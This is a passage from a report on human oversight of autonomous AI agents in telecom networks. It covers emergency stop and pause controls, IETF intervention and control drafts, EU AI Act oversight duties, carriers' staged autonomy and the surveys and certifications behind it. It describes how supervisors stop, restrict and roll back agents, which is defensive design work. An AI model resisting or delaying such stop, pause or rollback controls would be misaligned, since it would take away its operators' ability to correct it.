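An engineer who notices that an agent is doing damage needs a way to stop it without the agent's cooperation. Smith and Pai require several independent controls, so that if one fails, the others still work. An emergency stop shuts the whole agent down. A pause prevents further repairs but lets the agent keep monitoring and raising alarms, which is useful during planned maintenance. The agent must not delay either command or ask for confirmation.

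Neither control necessarily undoes what the agent has already changed. A switch will normally reverse an unconfirmed commit when the emergency stop ends the session, but a confirmed change stays in place until someone reverses it.

Smith and Pai also require the agent to return automatically to monitoring when it cannot notify a person through any configured channel. It must also stop making repairs if it loses contact with the language model or cannot write to its audit record. If it can no longer collect telemetry, it shuts down.

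These rules keep an agent from making changes that nobody knows about. They would also stop the agent during an outage like the one at Rogers, so the company could leave any pre-approved emergency action to a conventional script with its own limits.

A delivered message does not prove that anyone has read it. An agent may be able to open a ticket at three in the morning even if nobody will look at it until nine. To check that someone is available, the company could require an on-call engineer to confirm every hour that she is, and switch the agent to monitoring if she does not.

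*Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft from July 2026 that is still a work in progress, describes agents that act faster than people can supervise them. Wu and colleagues argue that sending every doubtful case to a person does not scale, and that most existing ways of intervening are all or nothing. An engineer can kill the agent's process or revoke its credentials, but neither step saves the agent's progress or limits the stop to one class of action.

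They suggest involving people between stages of work, when the reviewer has a complete plan, a risk assessment and a specific decision to make. For the filter change, the company could ask for approval after the verifier finishes and again before the rollout expands from five switches to 40.

The companion draft is *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* by Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026), engineers at Huawei, Cisco and Telefónica. Their design, ICON (intervention, control and observability), places an enforcement component between the agents and the system that supervises them. This component collects records from the agents, applies limits, and carries out commands to pause or stop them.

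Ma and colleagues require a pause that saves the agent's state and a hard stop that works even if the model is stuck in a loop. The supervisor must also be able to restrict an agent's access while it runs, such as from read-write to read-only. Rollback should work for a single step, a whole task, or every task in the same investigation. If the agent made three changes while pursuing a wrong theory about a fault, an engineer could reverse all three together.

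The draft sets requirements but does not define a protocol or report any tests. It also allows the supervisor to be another automated system, so a product could meet the requirements without any person watching the agent. A company that wants human control would have to specify which decisions go to a person.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

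The Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It does not require approval of every network change, so any of the four forms of control could be acceptable in some cases.

Under Annex III, AI is high-risk if it is intended for use as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure. Critical digital infrastructure includes public telecoms networks, cloud services and data centres. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, such as fire alarm controls in a cloud computing centre. They exclude components that serve only cybersecurity.

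The example company's agent is probably not high-risk, because it manages an ordinary internal network. A carrier's agent for routine configuration may not be high-risk either, but an agent responsible for keeping emergency calls available would be harder to classify.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 sets no maximum rate at which reviewers may miss errors. A carrier could warn its staff about automation bias, but testing them with planted errors would give much better evidence that their oversight works.

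## How operators and vendors have staged autonomy

Several carriers already let software make some changes to live networks without human approval, but still require approval for others. Most public accounts come from these carriers or their vendors, who rarely report how often a change was wrong.

### Lumen separates the diagnosis from the change

Lumen, a US carrier, built its network partly through mergers, so it runs old and new equipment from many vendors. Its early automation consisted of scripts and one-off tools that engineers wrote for local problems. Munalingal (2026), in *What Lumen’s Network Automation Journey Reveals About Building Safe, Scalable AI Operations*, describes what the company did next. He is an executive at Itential, an orchestration software vendor that has Lumen as a customer.

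Lumen first divided its routine work into small actions and combined these into workflows, each with checks before and after the change and a way to undo it. It then added AI, which groups alarms, works out what is probably wrong and how certain that diagnosis is, and proposes or triggers a workflow. A separate orchestration system applies the company's policies and makes the change.

Lumen tracked how often each workflow ran, how often it succeeded and what it saved. Workflows that ran without errors over time needed less human oversight, while those that affected revenue or customer traffic still required approval until the evidence justified a change. Munalingal does not name the first task that Lumen automated, or give success rates or the number of workflows that now run on their own.

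In this design, the track record covers the workflow, which is conventional software. A workflow that re-enables ports might succeed 300 times in a row because engineers chose when to run it. If an AI system then chooses the right workflow 95% of the time, and the workflow works 99.5% of the time, the right repair will happen in only about 94.5% of cases. A company that copies Lumen should also count how often the AI picks the wrong workflow.

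### Antenna adjustments without approval

When a cell site has a problem, an AI model at the Japanese carrier Rakuten Mobile tilts the antennas at neighbouring sites to cover the gap. Rakuten Symphony's *Let the machine convince you* (2025) reports that the model acts without approval in several prefectures and that the carrier is extending it nationwide. Rakuten Symphony is a sister company that sells network software, and the article's author previously helped to lead Rakuten Mobile's operations.

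At Rakuten Mobile, several engineers could review the same AI output and decide on it by majority vote. The article also outlines a scale for a typical operator, in which the AI would need about 70% confidence for low-risk uses such as promotions, 85% for tuning performance, and 95% for actions with a large effect on customers. The AI may act alone once engineers agree with 98% of its decisions. The article does not include the threshold Rakuten Mobile used for the antennas or the number of outages the model has prevented.

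Agreement is a weaker test than accuracy, because engineers who read the machine's reasoning first may accept its mistakes. A 98% agreement rate also means little without the number of decisions reviewed. If engineers disagreed with two decisions out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 6%, by the method used earlier for a trial with two errors. A 98% threshold would be too low for the example company's routing edits, which need more than 99.6%.

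Globe, a carrier in the Philippines, also lets software compensate for failed cells. The software works out new settings for nearby cells, applies them and confirms that performance has improved, according to TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025), an independent check of Globe's assessment of its own radio network. For faults in the links that connect radio equipment, the software only suggests repairs, and a person has to confirm the choice.

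T-Mobile used its autonomous network to make around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a US winter storm in January 2026, according to its chief technology officer in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026).

The three carriers probably automated the same kind of action because it carries limited risk. When a cell has failed, nearby customers have already lost coverage, so a poor adjustment can do less further harm. The effects stay within a few neighbouring cells, measurements soon show whether the adjustment helped, and the software can tilt the antenna back. Rakuten Symphony likewise says that automation is commonly used for recovery tasks when a network is already down, because the risk is limited. However, none of the three carriers' accounts describes a language model choosing the settings, so they are better evidence for which kind of action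 to automate than for the reliability of agents.

### China Mobile's two assessments in Guangdong

China Mobile, which has just over a billion mobile subscribers, has published unusually detailed evidence from Guangdong province, where it assessed fault management in its core network in April 2025 (China Mobile, 2025). The fault-management system automatically located the causes of more than 95% of faults, with an average accuracy above 90%. It also wrote repair scripts, could carry out repairs in 28 scenarios, and then tested whether calls and data worked again.

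Emergency repairs still needed a person's confirmation before they started, so the system was in the approved-write stage. The repair software could already be set to start repairs automatically, which suggests that China Mobile was withholding permission rather than waiting for the capability. The company described the manual steps as a shortcoming and planned to remove them and reach L4 in 2027.

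Guangdong's core network scored 3.6 for fault management, where top answers on every question would have earned 4.0. It missed the top answer on only two questions, both because people still made the decision. Human approval of repairs therefore lowered the score by only 0.4 points, so a high score is weak evidence that the software has unsupervised write access.

Guangdong's IP network, which carries traffic between sites, did receive 4.0 later that year. China Mobile Guangdong's *GB1059D IP Network Fault Management Questionnaire Evidence* (2025) describes how the system works there. Engineers state a goal in ordinary language, and a large AI model turns it into a series of diagnostic steps. When a fault ticket arrives, the system follows the steps for that type of fault and produces a diagnosis and a repair plan.

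| Fault | Share of tickets | Example of a cause or repair in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Port failure | 59.2% | A connected device had lost power |
| Device offline | 20.8% | Repair the power module and switch the device on |
| Optical fault | 9.7% | Fit a matching optical module |
| Hardware failure | 1.7% | Refasten the front panel |
| Interrupted tunnel | 1.1% | The system calculates another path |
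| Routing-protocol fault | No tickets | None |

For several of these faults, the system writes instructions and a technician does the repair. The example of a fault that the system can repair by itself is an interrupted tunnel (a path set up for particular traffic), and such faults make up about one ticket in 90. China Mobile Guangdong also gave itself the top answer on every question about routing-protocol faults, although it had no such tickets and submitted no examples. That category seems not to have counted toward the total score of 4.0, so the score is not evidence about work like the example company's routing edits.

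China Mobile has made a stronger claim about unsupervised changes. The carrier reports that a system it developed with Huawei led to closed loops fixing all software faults in an IP network, according to *China Mobile*, a case study by the consultancy STL Partners. Software faults may be a small share of all faults, since the Guangdong tickets mostly concern ports, power and optical parts.

TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* reports that China Mobile credits L4 operations centres with cutting back-office operations staff by more than 30% and average repair times by 30%. These figures don't include the number of wrong changes, which another operator would need to know before giving similar software the same permissions.

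### The designs from Juniper and Cisco

Juniper divides the path to what it calls a self-driving network into five stages. The first two collect telemetry and turn it into information about each user's connection, and the third recommends repairs. In the fourth, the customer's IT team either acts on a recommendation itself or gives Juniper's assistant, Marvis, permission to act. In the fifth, Marvis finds and resolves problems independently and keeps the team informed.

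The first two stages match the read-only stage, and the third is close to the propose stage. The fourth combines permission for Marvis to make one repair with permission to make all repairs of that type. These are very different, and the example company should keep them separate. Juniper leaves the decision to the customer and says it should depend on earned trust, but sets no maximum error rate for Marvis. It reports that customers have had at least 90% fewer network-related tickets and spend 80% less time managing their networks. It does not describe the customers or say how they measured these reductions.

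Cisco's *From Signal to Action* describes agents that diagnose a fault, repair it and check the result under shared rules. Cisco says it does not aim to remove operators from the loop. BizTech (2026) reports that Cisco's own IT department has begun to use early versions of these agents, which monitor systems and propose fixes in Webex, Cisco's messaging service. This reported use is at the propose stage, which is more cautious than the design Cisco offers to customers.

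The Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), an association of mobile operators and suppliers, defines five levels of AI adoption and matches each to the maturity of an operator's cloud software, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-driven operating model key to cloud-native, autonomous networks*. An operator with old, inconsistent systems would have to modernise them before giving AI a larger role. This is a sensible precondition because gates and rollback need reliable software, but reliable software is not evidence that an agent makes good decisions.

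### Write access withheld or withdrawn

In the Guangdong core network, Globe's radio links and Cisco's IT department, software proposed repairs and people decided whether to make them. None of these accounts describes an agent losing write access after receiving it. This is only weak evidence that withdrawals are rare, because carriers and their suppliers have little reason to publicise them. The closest public example is AWS, which disabled its DNS automation worldwide after the 2025 outage, but that software did not use a language model.

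The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous AI agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents in production. The prediction covers enterprise agents in general. It appears in *Why Network Leaders Aren’t Ready to Hand the Keys to AI Agents*, an article by Lefner, the chief product officer of the network automation vendor Gluware.

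Gartner criticizes companies that either lock an agent down completely or trust it completely, and recommends four levels that closely match the four stages used here. It also warns that reviewers under time pressure may approve everything, which would create a false sense of safety.

### A certified scenario is not a whole network

TM Forum presented 37 certifications for progress towards L4 in November 2025, according to Fierce Network's summary of the forum's March 2026 report. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports a later count from TM Forum's chief executive, who said at an event in Bangkok that L4 certifications had risen within a year from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20, with 87% of them in Asia. The earlier 37 probably included scores below L4, such as the 3.23 that TM Forum validated for Globe in November 2025.

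The 20 operators average fewer than three certifications each. A certification covers only one type of work in one part of a network, so a typical operator on the list has certified a small part of what it does.

China Mobile's scores for Guangdong province, for example, are higher than the average reported for its whole network. Guangdong scored 4.0 for faults in its IP network and 3.6 for faults in its core network, and China Mobile Guangdong's *GB1059F Home Broadband Service Assurance Questionnaire* (2025) gives 3.7 for home broadband. In an older interview, TM Forum's *China Mobile aims for widespread network autonomy by 2025*, a company researcher put the average for the whole production network at 2.85 and explained that 31 branches each ran their own area independently. The network has probably improved since then, but Guangdong's scores cover only one of those branches.

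Operators also choose which scenarios to submit. Bain found that the average score for tested scenarios rose by about 1.1 points to 3.7 between 2024 and 2025, but that most operators were still at L1 or L2 across all their work. Some of the rise may come from operators testing their best systems first.

Certification also depends partly on the assessor's judgement. Globe claimed a score of 3.41, and TM Forum reduced it to 3.23, partly because Globe had not shown that its system could turn business goals into targets. But the assessor gave Globe the top answer for automatic execution on fibre cuts, where the system locates the break and writes a work order for a repair crew. For expired security keys, the assessor accepted the top answer on decision-making although Globe had documented only an alert. In its March 2026 report, TM Forum calls the evaluation tool too subjective and too high-level,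 and it is working on improvements.

Estimates for whole networks vary but are much lower than the certified scores. Two come from ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026), which summarises an RCR Wireless article of 19 May 2026, and IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*. Fierce Network reports the others.

| Source of the estimate | Estimate for whole networks |
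|---|---|
| TM Forum, March 2026 | Most operators between L2 and L3; 21% of survey respondents put their company at L3 or above |
| TM Forum, May 2026 | Industry between 1.5 and 2.1 |
| IBM with TM Forum | Average of 1.9 |
| Accenture, a consultancy | 79% of operators at L0 or L1 |

The first and last estimates cannot both describe the same industry, because 79% of operators at L0 or L1 and 21% at L3 or above would leave none at L2. TM Forum's 21%, up from 19% a year earlier, comes from 125 people at 80 companies who rated their own employers. The two middle estimates agree more closely, at around L2, where people still make the decisions.

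### What people accept and what they use

Three surveys of company networks seem to show far more enthusiasm. Cisco and the research firm Omdia asked IT and network leaders about AI agents. *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* (Desmond, 2026) describes the answers, and Cisco summarizes them in *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026). Extreme Networks, another equipment maker, surveyed senior executives. Its head of AI engineering reports the main result in Nispel (2026), *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking*, and Extreme Networks' *State of AI for Networking 2026* (2026) describes the sample. The Network Automation Forum, a community of automation engineers, ran the third survey, and Lefner reports its results.

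| Survey and sponsor | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with Omdia, 2026 | 1,000 IT and network leaders | Are you comfortable giving AI a high or fully autonomous role? | 80% |
| Cisco, with Omdia, 2026 | Organisations that use AI | Do you have agentic AI in production for network operations? | 51% |
| Extreme Networks, 2026 | 200 top executives and vice presidents of IT | Would you trust agents to take specific, narrow actions without oversight? | 89% |
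| Extreme Networks, 2026 | The same | Would you allow fully autonomous decisions? | 10% |
| Network Automation Forum, 2025 | 681 people in 58 countries | Do you have AI with access to production network data and systems? | 3.04% |

Cisco's 80% combines 56% who would accept AI actions only if a person approved them and 24% who would accept them without human oversight. The larger group wants the approved-write stage, which is not autonomy in the usual sense. Yet 82% were comfortable with AI making some kinds of production change on its own. These answers are consistent if respondents judge each class of action separately, and so are Extreme's figures of 89% and 10%.

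The sample size of Cisco's survey is uncertain, since Desmond gives 1,000 respondents and Cisco's summary refers to 1,396. Desmond also says that 51% of all respondents have agents in production, but Cisco's summary limits that figure to organisations that use AI. About three quarters of respondents use AI for network operations, so if Cisco's summary is right, about 38% of all organisations surveyed would have agents in production.

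That is still more than 12 times the Network Automation Forum's 3%. The forum's figure comes from fewer than 681 people, because 20 of 681 would be 2.94% and 21 would be 3.08%. Probably not everyone saw or answered the question. The organiser, Chris (2025), wrote in his invitation, *2025 State of Network Automation Survey*, that people with more advanced automation would get additional questions. If they were the only ones who answered the AI question, the share among all respondents could be lower than 3%.

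The 3% may also include AI with read-only access, since the question covers access to data as well as systems. Another 13.5% were developing or testing AI, and about 45% had no plans for it. Separately, 1.52% had fully autonomous repair of any kind, which could include ordinary scripts.

Timing explains part of the gap between the surveys. The forum collected its answers around September 2025, a year before Cisco published its results, and use has probably grown since. But adoption would have had to grow more than twelvefold in a year to explain the whole gap. LeMagIT's *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026) reports that agents still mostly advise network teams, although autonomous systems are gaining ground.

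The surveys also reached different people. Cisco and Extreme surveyed leaders and executives, who approve budgets and may hear a pilot described as a deployment. The forum invited anyone who could edit the configuration of a production network or who led such a team, including people with no experience of automation. Its respondents volunteered, so they do not represent the industry either. Lefner thinks they are probably more interested in automation than most. If so, the true figure for 2025 would be even lower.

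The word "agent" is also broad. Extreme Networks reports that 79% of its respondents had deployed AI agents, but a company could truthfully say yes whether it had one assistant that answered questions about Wi-Fi or software that changed routes across its whole network. Sponsors that sell agents have little incentive to narrow the question. Lefner's company also has an interest, since it sells tools that it presents as a safer route to automation, and his article uses the low figures to argue for them.

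People who accept the idea may still not be ready to carry it out. The forum's respondents named skills gaps (27%), resistance within the organisation (20%) and cultural friction (14%) as barriers to automation. Lefner also cites a Gartner survey of 360 IT application leaders, in which only 13% strongly agreed that they had the right governance for AI agents. Cisco's respondents wanted approval gates, policy limits, ways to override the agent and permanent records. An executive can be comfortable with agents that have these safeguards and still have no such agents in use, because the company has not yet built the safeguards.

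### Whether full autonomy is the goal

Telefónica aims to reach L4 by 2030 in Spain, Brazil and Germany, three of its four main markets. Its technology chief told TelecomTV's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (2026) that the programme covers every process from design to operations, whereas some operators focus on one area, such as faults. China Mobile wants its Guangdong core network to repair faults entirely without manual intervention. Bain reports that Google Fiber hoped to reach L5 on its backbone by the end of 2025.

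Supporters of this goal argue that people are now the weaker part of the system. TM Forum attributes the vast majority of outages to human error during changes. Zeus Kerravala, an industry analyst, told Desmond that agents will make mistakes but far fewer than people, and compared them with driverless cars. Cisco calculates that an average organisation would need about 100 specialists to investigate its network alerts by hand, but a typical team has 5 to 15 people. As a result, teams close 46% of alerts without investigating them.

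The figures on alerts strongly support using AI to read and diagnose, because an agent can investigate an alert without permission to change anything, but they are much less relevant to who should approve a routing edit. Human error during changes is a reason to check every change automatically, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The comparison with cars depends on accident records from many similar journeys, and no one has published an equivalent record of agents' changes to live networks. An agent that manages thousands of devices could also repeat one mistake on all of them.

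Others want people to keep certain decisions permanently. Nispel calls this "guided autonomy", in which AI handles routine work such as diagnostics and performance tuning, while people keep control of policy changes and security-sensitive actions. *Uniform standards, regulatory support key to zero-touch telecom networks* (Samant, 2026) reports on a conference in India in October 2026, where the head of telecoms at AWS said that people would continue to make high-level decisions and set the rules. An executive at the Indian carrier Reliance Jio commented only on timing, saying it would take "quite some time" to close the loop completely.

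Many operators hold a position between these two. NGMN's August 2026 report describes agents as a realistic route to L4, but NGMN's chairman, also technology chief of the French carrier Orange, called for careful use of general-purpose agents and human intervention when necessary. He added that operators will have to take controlled risks to learn, according to InfoCom's *NGMN* (2026). In the same article, China Mobile's representative asked for shared test environments and evidence about how agents behave.

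L4 under TM Forum's blueprint still allows people to review high-risk commands, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether that review should eventually end. Bain suggests that in some cases L4 may deliver 90% of the value with less cost and risk than aiming directly for L5. It gives no calculation, but the example company's figures are consistent with the claim. Unsupervised port fixes gain the company $3,648 a week. Even a perfect agent would add only $200 a week by also making the one routing edit without approval, so the company could keep an engineer in charge of routing permanently at very little cost.

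A large carrier might decide differently, because waiting for an engineer during an outage can cost it far more. That gives it more reason to automate some high-risk repairs, but a failed repair could also disconnect more customers.
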